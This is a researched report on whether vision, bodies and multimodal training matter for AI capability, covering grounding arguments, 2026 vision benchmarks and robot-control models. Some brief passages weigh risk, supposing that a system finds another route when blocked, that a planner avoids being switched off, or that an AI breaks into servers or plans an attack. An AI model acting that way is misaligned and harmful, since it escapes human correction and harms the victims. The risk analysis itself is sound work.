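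LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). They want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for systems that specialise. The goal they propose instead is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also take on useful tasks that people can't. They care about how quickly a system adapts to a new task rather than how many tasks it can already do.

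This is much closer to Chollet's view than the title suggests. It also gives little reason to worry less about risk, because fast learning would help a system find another route when one is blocked.

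## What does perception add to a model trained on text?

The models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 did so without sight, because they received every frame of every game as rows of numbers. Training on pictures might still teach a model things that text cannot, and if so, it would reason better even about problems stated in words. Processing pictures and sound also gives a trained system access to things that don't arrive as text, such as a screen, a security camera or a person's face.

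Training on pictures might teach a model something essential to reasoning that it can't learn from any amount of text, or it might only let the model handle visual information. In the second case, a captioning program or a helpful human could make up much of the difference for a text-only system. Researchers can test which is true by comparing how models trained with and without pictures perform on text-only problems.

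### How a picture enters a language model

A language model works on numbers. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through many layers, where each picks up information from the others, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. A picture can go through the same network once software has turned it into vectors too:

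1. The software resizes the picture, say to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It cuts the picture into square patches 16 pixels wide. Fourteen fit across and fourteen down, which makes 196.
3. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 768 numbers, x.
4. The model computes z = Wx + p, where W is a grid of learned weights and p marks the patch's position. The vector z is as long as a word's vector.
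5. The 196 picture vectors join the word vectors in one sequence.

From then on, the vector for "dog" in a question can pick up information from the patches that show a dog, just as it would from other words.

Pictures take many tokens. At one frame per second, an hour of video takes 705,600 tokens, about as many as five or six novels. Shrinking a picture saves tokens but loses detail. On a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, a letter 16 pixels high would end up about 2 pixels high. Many models therefore keep pictures larger and use more tokens for them.

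### Matching, attaching and training together

Contrastive training teaches a model which pictures and captions belong together. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the best-known example. One network turns each picture into a vector and another does the same for each caption. In a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture i and caption j. Training minimises

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

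averaged with the same expression for choosing a picture to fit each caption. The part in square brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, and τ controls how strongly it favours the closest match. Suppose there are two pairs, τ is 0.1, and similarity is 0.3 for right captions and 0.1 for wrong ones. The right caption then gets a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If the model couldn't tell the captions apart, the loss would be 0.69. A model trained only this way can search a photo library but can't write a sentence about a photo.

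To build a model that can write sentences about pictures, developers usually attach a picture encoder to a language model that has already been trained. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: an encoder that turns the input into vectors, a language model that does the reasoning, and an interface that converts the output of one into a form the other can use. The developers then train the combined model on questions and answers about pictures.

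The alternative is to train one network on pictures and text from the start. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, do this without a separate encoder, using a single layer to turn patches into vectors. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, train a network to produce pictures as well as text. For text, the loss is the usual one, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. For pictures, they blend the picture's vectors z₀ with random noise ε:

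zₜ = (1 − t) × ε + t × z₀

The model receives the blend and predicts z₀ − ε, the direction from noise to picture. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture by following its predictions in small steps. The total loss is the text loss plus three times the picture loss. Even this network does not learn vision entirely on its own, because by default a frozen encoder already trained on captioned images processes the pictures first.

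The attached design matters most for risk. Anyone who has the weights of a capable text-only model can give it perception later by adding an encoder, which takes far less computing power than the original training did.

### Does training on pictures improve reasoning about text?

Training one network on many kinds of data doesn't guarantee that they help each other. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters to caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It reached more than half of an expert's score on over 450 of 604 tasks. But when the researchers tested it on new tasks, its earlier training helped with some and not with others, such as the Atari game Boxing. A year later, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta studied seven kinds of data in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They found that two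 kinds compete for capacity in a small model but can start to help each other in a larger one. Their formula predicted that speech and text would start to help each other at around 30 billion parameters, and a model of that size did beat separate models for speech and text.

Several studies from 2026 test the effect of pictures on text-only problems more directly. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a matching puzzle. The text lists some coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigns an item to each shape. The model must output the item that goes with "red". After training on lists of up to eight shapes, it was perfect on lists of that length but got only 37.2% right on longer ones. The researchers then trained it on the same puzzle with pictures in place of the written list, and later mixed the text version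 back in. Its score on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, even though the training still never used more than eight shapes.

The reason was that the text-only model had learned to find the answer by its place in the list, a shortcut that fails on longer lists. Pictures have no such order, so the model had to link the colour to the shape itself, and it kept doing so when it returned to text. Part of the gain came from sequence length rather than sight, because a picture takes up many more tokens than a short list and so trained the model on longer sequences. When Buzeta and colleagues padded the text with meaningless tokens instead of adding pictures, the score rose to 57.5%, and pictures and padding together brought it to 83.6%. In this experiment, pictures improved the model by preventing it from relying on the shortcut, which a well-designed text exercise might also do. The same pattern appears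 in a real product, though. Qwen3-VL-8B, the version of Alibaba's model that handles images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, against 62.6% for the plain language model.

Wu and colleagues looked for broader benefits. They trained models of up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and added up to 75 billion tokens of picture data. The largest model averaged 44.8% on 16 text tests without pictures and 46.0% with the most pictures. On mazes and maps described in words, it scored 36.0% without pictures and 41.4% with them. Wu and colleagues consider the maze and map result the most compelling evidence of transfer, but it is weaker than it looks. The text-only model had scored 40.3% on the same test nine-tenths of the way through training, and the model with pictures had trained on 30% more data in all. For a fairer comparison, they estimate that a model trained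 on this mixture needs about 17% more computing to predict text as well as a text-only model.

Another approach is to look inside a model and see whether it uses anything visual when there is nothing to look at. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for pictures and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as a direction v. While the model worked on problems stated entirely in words, they removed the part of each internal vector h that lay along v:

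h ← h − (h · v) × v

In Meta's Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written directions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a matching effect, so the model seems to rely on something that pictures helped to shape.

It is less clear whether a model can acquire this internal direction only from pictures. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, made a difference of just 2.0 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chameleon's picture training introduced the effect. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so its internal directions may not match LLaMA's, and LLaMA could have a different spatial direction. The comparison with Alibaba's models is more informative because Qwen2.5-VL was built on the text-only Qwen2.5. Removing the direction from the text-only 7B model hurt performance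 on spatial problems by 18.5 points more than on logical ones, so the direction already mattered before any picture training. A model can evidently learn a good deal about space from text. The experiment shows that the models use this internal direction when following directions, but not that picture training made either model better at doing so.

Training a model on images can also make it worse at some text tasks. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small text model, lost 23.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after it was trained to answer questions about images, though its general knowledge hardly suffered. Training on raw video beforehand reduced the GSM8K loss to 18.6 points. Earlier developers had limited this kind of damage by mixing in text-only examples, but this image training included none.

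Even in joint training, the drop in performance may come from the words that accompany the pictures. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on text and uncaptioned video predicted ordinary text as well as one trained on text alone, but adding captioned pictures made its predictions slightly worse. They suspect the cause is the captions, which don't read like normal prose. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a study of training with limited data, comes to a similar view. Its text-only models briefly fell behind the multimodal ones and then overtook them, and part of the multimodal models' disadvantage remained when the researchers removed the images but kept the language data.

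Adding images therefore does little harm to reasoning as long as the text stays good, and it helps mainly with spatial reasoning and with keeping track of which thing is which.

On this evidence, training a model without pictures is a modest handicap. But most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and no leading developer appears to have published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without pictures.

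### Text improves vision more reliably

Evidence that text helps a model with images is easier to find. Tong and colleagues trained models on different combinations of text and image data, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently made the model better at generating images. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the tests begin with a written description.

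They also found that a model answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of something else, whether plain text, video or captioned pictures, than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. In related work, *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) uses text-only reasoning exercises to improve how models reason about sound and video.

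One explanation is that text and pictures describe the same world, so models trained on either learn to represent it in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed close together. If a vision model places a photo of a heron close to photos of an egret and a stork, a language model with similar representations should place the three captions close together too. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the representations were still mostly different, with a highest overlap of only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1.

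### The dictionary and the octopus

Some researchers think experiments like these miss the point, because a system that has only processed text doesn't know what any of it is about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more symbols.

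Harnad proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. He suggested that a basic set of words gets its meaning from the senses through "iconic" representations, which are copies of what the senses take in, and "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that identify a kind of thing. Other words can then get their meaning from combinations of the basic ones, so someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. If he is right, a system needs some perception but perhaps not very much. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was addressing only the symbolic AI of his day, which worked by explicit rules, and not neural networks.

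Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". In their best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually starts replying as one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. When she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her.

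Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2022, ChatGPT could give sensible advice about bears when it handled only text. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively against the theory, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's judgements of its answers. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover systems trained on more than form.

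Bender and Koller make a similar exception for computer code. They argue that a model that had seen only the source code of Java programs could not learn what the programs do, but they grant that tests written into the code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would give it "partial grounding". The internet is full of similar material, including error logs, worked examples and tables of measurements. No widely used model learns from form alone in Bender and Koller's strict sense, so their thesis could be true and still have little bearing on the models people use.

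Another of Bender and Koller's examples is closer to being testable. A system trains on English text and many photos, with nothing linking the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a photo are jumping. They consider this plainly impossible. If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis were fully correct, the system's representations of text and images would share the same structure, and it might be able to match them without labels. The overlap of 0.16 is far short of that shared structure.

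### Does understanding require a body?

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that even pictures are not enough, and that AI needs a body both to become AGI and to convince people that it has. They reason that the verdict is subjective because there is no agreed test for AGI, and that a system that can't succeed in the real world would not persuade anyone. The point about persuasion has little bearing on danger, since a system can do harm whether or not people agree that it is AGI.

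*Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) concludes that real understanding comes from acting on the world and learning from the response. It relies partly on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally.

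Their idea of a body doesn't require eyes or limbs. One of their examples is an intelligent network router that senses traffic, controls it and adapts. Software agents already meet part of that standard. An agent with access to a computer can type a command, read the result and try something else, so words like "file" and "password" refer to things it can act on. Bender and Koller also count bank accounts and file systems among the things that language can be about. Such an agent usually lacks lasting learning, because its weights don't change as it works. Still, if grounding comes from interaction, a system can get some of it through text, in the same computer environment where a cyberattack would happen.

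Kadambi and colleagues want AI to have internal as well as external embodiment. External embodiment means interacting with the surroundings, while internal embodiment means keeping track of one's own bodily state, as people do with hunger, temperature and fatigue. Their 2025 paper describes AI models failing on point-light displays, in which a few moving dots mark the joints of a walking person. People recognise the walker at once, but one model called the dots a constellation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor, but could still fail when the display was rotated slightly. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training to fix errors like this, but their more basic objection is that the model has never had a body of its own to compare with the one in the display.

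In April 2026 the same team published a fuller version of the argument in the journal *Neuron*. They now stress safety, according to *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, a University of Southern California article (McNulty, 2026). "Today's AI systems have no built-in costs or disincentives," Kadambi says in the article, whereas an animal has to keep its body stable and weigh risks. UCLA Health quotes her as calling the human body "a kind of built-in safety system".

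This may be true of people, but it is risky to copy. A planner already has an indirect reason to avoid being switched off, and a system built to keep its internal state within safe limits would have a more direct one. The team hopes such a system would also care about the state of others. However, in the evidence they cite, artificial agents helped each other only when their designers had linked the agents' internal states, so having a body was not enough to make them help.

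### Spiegel's case against joining modalities

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that adding images, sound and movement will not make up for the limits of training on text. Spiegel thinks that AGI must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that combining separate models of text, vision and action will not produce it. In Spiegel's view, interaction with the world has to come first, and the division into modalities should emerge from that interaction.

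The essay also discusses how developers join modalities. Contrastive training pulls a picture and its caption towards the same point as if each had only one match, though a picture has many correct captions and an instruction can be carried out in many ways. Newer methods avoid that assumption but still put everything into one shared vector space. Spiegel objects that a vector's meaning depends on the decoder that turns it into words or pixels. If each decoder has its own training objective, "dog" may mean slightly different things in each. Spiegel also doubts that text and images should be separate streams, since people see both with the same eyes.

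Tong and colleagues found that a model got better at both text and pictures when each had its own processing blocks instead of shared ones, which suggests that the division is useful. They then gave the model a large pool of small blocks, called experts, and let it learn which ones to use for each token. It did better still, though it also had many more weights. Most experts came to specialise in text and some in pictures, while the later layers contained more that handled both. The model used largely the same experts to describe pictures as to generate them. Spiegel recommends a similar division of labour, worked out by the network itself, but this one emerged from passive data.

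The claim that interaction must come first has less support. Tong and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement, and use those predictions to plan a route. They kept the total amount of training data the same and varied the share that came from robot navigation. Performance levelled off when that share reached 1%. Unlike the kitten that could only watch, this model learned most of what it needed from ordinary video. However, the test used recorded journeys, and predicting a view is much easier than untying a knot.

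### World models in networks trained on sequences

The main reply to the grounding argument is that a network may have to model the world to predict text about it. The standard example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A second program could then use the network's internal activity to work out which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered that activity to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it was using the information about the board and not just storing it.

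Spiegel objects that a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, while there is no reason to think that text determines the state of the physical world. People can also play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Other researchers have found that the network relies partly on rough rules, for example that a square is empty if its name has not come up before a certain other move. These rules work in most games but fail in some. Spiegel suspects that language models are largely collections of such rules.

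The objection about rough rules is fair, but a network can use some flawed rules and still have a useful world model of the board, as people do. The objection about physical tasks limits what the Othello result can show, but it doesn't apply to the spatial direction in the text-only Qwen model, which came from ordinary writing rather than a game. Models have also worked out the hidden rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though those games are symbolic too.

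GPT-6 Astra's mathematics scores and Claude's attack on HAWK both came from working with symbols. Both models can process images, so these results don't prove that text alone would have been enough. They also don't refute Spiegel, who would say that mathematics, like Othello, "resides in the land of symbols". But software, passwords and bank transfers are symbolic too, so a system that is hopeless at physical tasks such as sweeping could still do great damage by working with symbols.

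### Which predictions have been tested?

| Prediction | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Bender and Koller: a system trained on form alone will fail when an answer depends on what words refer to | GPT-2 failed; later text-only chatbots succeeded, but with human feedback in their training |
| Tan and Jaiswal: a language-only system won't convince people that it is AGI | Divided: a commentary in *Nature* declared that language models had got there, and many readers disagreed |
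| Spiegel: models become more limited as tasks move away from their training data | True of ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, no longer true by autumn |
| Spiegel: joined modalities won't produce human-level physical reasoning and movement | Open; it depends on robots |
| Kadambi and colleagues: internal bodily states will make AI safer | Untested in multimodal language models |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues: different kinds of data help each other in a large enough model | Confirmed for speech and text at 30 billion parameters |

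The sceptics' predictions have done worst on tasks that consist of symbols, and remain unsettled on physical tasks. Their deeper claim, that these systems don't understand what they are doing, leads to few predictions of its own. Bender and Koller considered a model trained only on separate texts in two languages. If it learned to translate between them as well as a model trained on paired translations, they suggested, this might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about any task a model learns, including breaking into a server, where the harm to the victims would be the same whether or not the system understood what it was doing.

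## How well do current models see?

A model that accepts images may still see them badly. In 2026 several research groups tested leading models on images that almost anyone can understand, and early in the year most of the models did worse than small children. But the best models now beat people at reading documents and charts, and have become good at operating a computer by sight. A system with such uneven visual ability can use some routes to broad impact more easily than others.

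### Puzzles from children's books

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) describes BabyVision, a test of visual skills that children develop before or alongside language. Its 388 questions involve spotting small differences, following lines and paths, picturing three-dimensional arrangements or recognising patterns. The researchers took the question types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They left out images that needed much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts had to agree on every answer.

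Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest among the models, at 49.7%, about 15 points ahead of the next. Adults averaged 94.1%. In a pilot study, six-year-olds beat Gemini by about 20 points. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that this comparison included 80 children and that most models scored below the average three-year-old. Following lines was especially hard, with Gemini scoring 13.2% on a task that required connecting the two ends of a line, compared with 89.5% for adults.

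Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of illustrated questions from 30 university subjects. Chen and colleagues suggest that models make up for weak vision by relying on language. They cite an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures. Children often solve visual puzzles by drawing on the page, so the team also adapted 280 of its own questions for image generators, which mark the answer on the picture instead of writing it. The generators showed promise at following lines and spotting differences, but were not reliable.

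### Tracing a rope

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test of tasks that people can't solve at a glance. It has 17 kinds of task with five items each. The solver has to count scattered things, follow a connected path, or compare shapes in different parts of an image. A program draws the exact layout, which fixes the right answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photo. Tangled loops, for example, become ropes on driftwood.

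OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the most items, 9 of the 85 (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%), although it led most rankings for reasoning and coding. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. Thinking for longer hardly helped. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 10.6% at its highest, which cost almost a hundred times as much. At the lowest setting, it did no better with the picture than without it.

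In one of the tasks, a rope starts at a green "S", crosses itself repeatedly and passes several labelled points before it ends. The solver must list the labels in the order the rope passes them. Suppose a model first describes the photo as a brown rope tangled on driftwood, starting at the lower left, with eight crossings, mostly near the middle. Even if this is all true, the description doesn't specify which way the rope continues after each crossing. If it leaves two possible continuations at each of the eight crossings, up to 2⁸ = 256 routes fit the description, and only one is right.

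A longer description, such as a few hundred coordinates listed in order along the rope, could record its route exactly, but the model would have to trace the rope to write them down. It can't note all the important details in advance, because which details matter depends on how far it has traced. A person tracing the rope looks at a crossing, sees which way the rope bends, moves on, and goes back if something seems wrong.

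In principle a model could do the same. The vectors that represent the picture remain available while it reasons, so it could attend to a different part of the picture at each step. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat repeated looking as a question about behaviour that can't be answered from the architecture. On the three tasks that require an ordered list, the models mostly went wrong within the first two steps. In 18 runs across several models and reasoning settings, they didn't complete a single route.

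The models failed differently when they had to compare two panels and report what had changed. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and reported no false ones, the same result a solver would get by always answering "no change" without looking at the panels.

A caption can replace sight for a text-only model when the image is a street sign, but for the rope, the model would have to query a vision program about each crossing, and the program would have to get every one right.

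### Can a model write a program to see for it?

Zhang and colleagues also gave the same 85 items to three coding agents, which could write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Code solved 24.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 50.6% with Fable 5, while OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 37.6%. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per item.

Code helped most when it could turn the question into a measurement. To count copies of a shape, for example, an agent can cut out the original and compare it with each candidate. The three agents solved between 43% and 66% of the comparison tasks. Of the 25 items that involve following a path, Codex solved one and the Fable 5 agent solved ten. No agent ever correctly counted the loops in a tangle.

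One item shows a network of strands joined by beads on a cobbled surface, and asks how many enclosed regions there are. For a connected network, the answer is

regions = strands − beads + 1

The picture has 77 strands and 68 beads, so there are 10 regions. Codex used the correct formula, but its program missed part of the network among the cobbles and counted only 67 strands and 56 beads, so it answered 12. In another item, an agent's program misidentified a shadowed hedge as a path through a maze. The agent looked at the image with the route marked on it and accepted the route, even though it ran through the hedge.

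This kind of failure matters for long plans because an agent that can't see its program's mistakes has no cue to retry and may carry a wrong answer into the next stage.

### Easy for people, hard for GPT-6 Astra

The newer models see much better. In November, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported results for GPT-6 Astra and seven other models on 2,876 short-answer questions, which cover counting, reading, tracking, charts, spatial relations and other skills. A question was included only if three people had each independently answered it correctly, so there is no overall human score to compare with the models' scores.

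Astra did best, solving 65.6% of the questions. A question counts as solved if any of three answers is right, so this figure overstates how reliable the model is. Astra's score on a single try must lie between about 30% and 65.6%. It would be about 30% if Astra had the same chance p of solving every question, since 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656, and 65.6% if Astra always solved some questions and never solved the others.

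Counting was the hardest skill for most of the models. Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions within three tries, and no other model did better. In one question, the picture contains 106 rings of the same colour as a marked ring, and Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Astra also made reading errors. When a comic-book speech bubble contained the letters "cirto", it substituted a familiar word, answering "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times.

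But Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved only 37.2% of the whole test and 10.7% of the counting questions. The score on line-tracing questions rose from 28% to 84%. That part of the test has 25 questions, and a line may be easier to follow than a rope on driftwood. Still, the improvement suggests the weakness ActiveVision exposed in July may not last long.

### How low scores can mislead

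Astra's counting score is poor partly because of how Su and colleagues chose the questions. After checking that people could answer them, they removed the ones that models had already mastered. Suppose a model can solve 800 out of 1,000 counting questions. If the designers remove 750 of those 800, the same model will solve only 50 of the remaining 250, and its score will fall from 80% to 20%. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) report in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* that Astra scored 82.7 on other counting tests, against 94.0 for people. Su and colleagues caution that their scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

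A different problem with ActiveVision is that it has only 85 items. A score of 10.6% is therefore compatible with a true success rate between about 6% and 19%. For Fable 5, the range is about 1% to 10%. The ranges overlap, so we can't really tell from this test which of the two models sees better. But the gap between either model and people is far too large to be due to chance.

Scores on older tests have also risen fast. Later in 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision, according to NVIDIA, which offers the model to developers. Unlike the January models, Kimi could use Python, so some of the increase may come from the programs it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than any model in the published ActiveVision and HumanSightBench results and would probably score higher.

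Some of the weakness may lie in how models look at an image rather than in what they are able to see in it. A team at Moonshot built PerceptionBench, which they describe as a test of the most basic visual skills, separate from knowledge and reasoning (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In October, Yao, Qiu and colleagues used it to check a new training method (*Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, 2026). They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to find buttons and other targets on screenshots, and let the models request enlarged crops. The models earned one reward for finding the target and another for choosing crops that closely matched its position.

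This second phase of training raised the two models' PerceptionBench scores by about 3 and 7 points, although the test contains no screenshots. The vision encoder was frozen and only the language model changed, so the language model must have learned to make better use of what the encoder could already supply. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the correct final answer, performance on screenshots improved but the PerceptionBench score fell. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's vision a good deal by teaching it where to look, without building a new encoder.

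### Reading, pointing and clicking

In September, Rasheed and colleagues compared six leading models with people and with specialised vision programs on 55 tests. The human scores come from the individual tests, so they don't all reflect the same kind of person.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
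| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what is in an image | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra does best on pictures that contain text or symbols, and on questions it can answer by reasoning about a few clear objects. It does worst on microscope images. In the pathology examples, it could find and outline a cell nucleus but often couldn't tell its type. It also has trouble with exact measurement. When it reconstructed a three-dimensional scene from several photos, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised program.

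Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MarrBench*, found a similar pattern in November. Their 54 tasks ask for a drawn answer, such as the outline of every object or the shape of a wall behind furniture. The model looks at the image and writes a program that draws the answer. The program never receives the image, so unlike the coding agents' programs on ActiveVision, it can't do the seeing for the model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol tied for second, five points behind. All ten models scored 14 to 36 points higher on getting the answer roughly right than on getting it right to the pixel. This gap is more meaningful than the total scores, because Tang and colleagues adjusted the generated tasks until Kimi K3 scored between 25 and 65.

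Operating a computer by sight requires accurate pointing but little measurement. The model receives a screenshot, clicks or types, and gets a new screenshot. ScreenSpot-Pro tests one step, finding the right control in a detailed screenshot of professional software. OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra, 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, all without tools.

OSWorld 2.0 tests models on whole computer tasks. On the tasks that work without an internet connection, Astra scored 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. These scores include partial credit, so each model probably finished a smaller share of the tasks completely. OpenAI estimates that Astra took around 40 minutes per task and Sol around 75. A model can also fail a task because it plans poorly, so the benchmark is a less exact measure of sight than ScreenSpot-Pro.

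If each click had a 92.7% chance of landing correctly and mistakes could never be undone, an agent would get through fifty clicks only about 2% of the time. Agents do far better than that because the next screenshot usually shows when they have opened the wrong menu, and they can close it. Screens also suit language-based models because most buttons have names and can be located with one pair of coordinates. A tangled rope has no named parts, and one pair of coordinates can't describe how it lies.

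Models can also learn to read dense notation that is very different from ordinary text. On a test of transcribing string quartets from sheet music, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, and Sol scored 0.19.

### Video and sound

In a video, the evidence is spread over time as well as space. *PerceptionComp* consists of 1,114 multiple-choice questions about 279 crowded videos, and each question requires going back to several different moments.

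On the video tests that Rasheed and colleagues used, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.6, slightly ahead of Astra but seven points below people. Astra was much worse at finding when something happened, scoring 38.6, though this was a little better than the previous best model. It followed the outlines of moving objects fairly well, scoring 84.5, but a specialised program scored 91.0.

*BVB* (2026) sets a more demanding task, in which an agent watches a video and rebuilds it as a program for Blender, a 3D graphics package. In September, Astra ranked first with 70.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 66.2. Mistakes in the rebuilt scene can show what a model misunderstood, which is often unclear from a multiple-choice answer.

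All of these are tests of vision. On the AGI score, which also covers hearing, GPT-5 did somewhat better at hearing than at seeing.

### Which routes to harm need good eyesight?

A model that sees badly can still be dangerous through text. Breaking into servers and finding flaws in cryptography required little or no vision, and neither does persuading someone by email. Vision does make a capable model more dangerous to the extent that it lets the model use more software. Many programs and websites offer no convenient way for other software to control them, so a text-only model would need somebody to build a connection. A model that can find the right button nine times out of ten can use them as they are.

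Poor vision is an obstacle when the important information exists only as a complicated image. Zhang and colleagues point out that radiologists and cell counters have to scan a whole image without missing anything, people tracing nerve fibres through microscope images have to follow paths, and fingerprint examiners have to make fine comparisons. An AI trying to develop a pathogen by itself might have to judge cell cultures under a microscope, and one planning an attack on a factory might have to work out the wiring from photographs. Current models would make many mistakes at both tasks and wouldn't always notice them.

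But an attacker can often get around a model's weak vision. A wiring plan may exist as a file, and many laboratory instruments report numbers, so the model may not need to interpret images. Specialised vision programs can handle some of the tasks that do require it. For example, Astra scored 26.4 at locating small objects in satellite images, while a program built for the job scored 75.5.

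## Can current systems act in the physical world, and would a threat need them to?

A language model that is poor at interpreting images can use a specialised vision program, and one that is poor at controlling robots can similarly use a trained robot controller. During 2026 the best language models went from mostly failing to control robots on their own to ranking above dedicated robot models on some tests. They are still very slow, and robots of every kind perform worse in unfamiliar places than in prepared ones. How much these weaknesses limit the danger depends on which parts of a harmful plan require physical action.

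### From camera image to movement

In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job, such as cleaning up a spill, into small steps. Other software had to carry out each step, and producing the movements proved harder than planning them, as Williams explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). A year later Google researchers took a language model that could already process pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It controls an arm in a loop:

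1. The model receives the current camera image and an instruction, such as "move the banana to the 3", as one sequence of vectors.
2. It outputs numbers for the gripper's next movement. In the usual format there are seven: three for how far to move in each direction, three for how to rotate, and one for opening or closing.
3. A language model outputs tokens, so RT-2 divides each number's range into 256 steps and uses a token for each step. If one command can move the gripper up to 5 centimetres either way, a step is about 0.4 millimetres.
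4. Ordinary control software works out how far each joint has to turn. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the loop starts again.

Training minimises the same kind of loss as for text:

L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | image, instruction, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here the a's are the numbers recorded while a person steered the robot, so the model learns to copy that person. If the robot drifts off the demonstrated path, the model receives images that were not in any demonstration, and its next command is likely to be worse.

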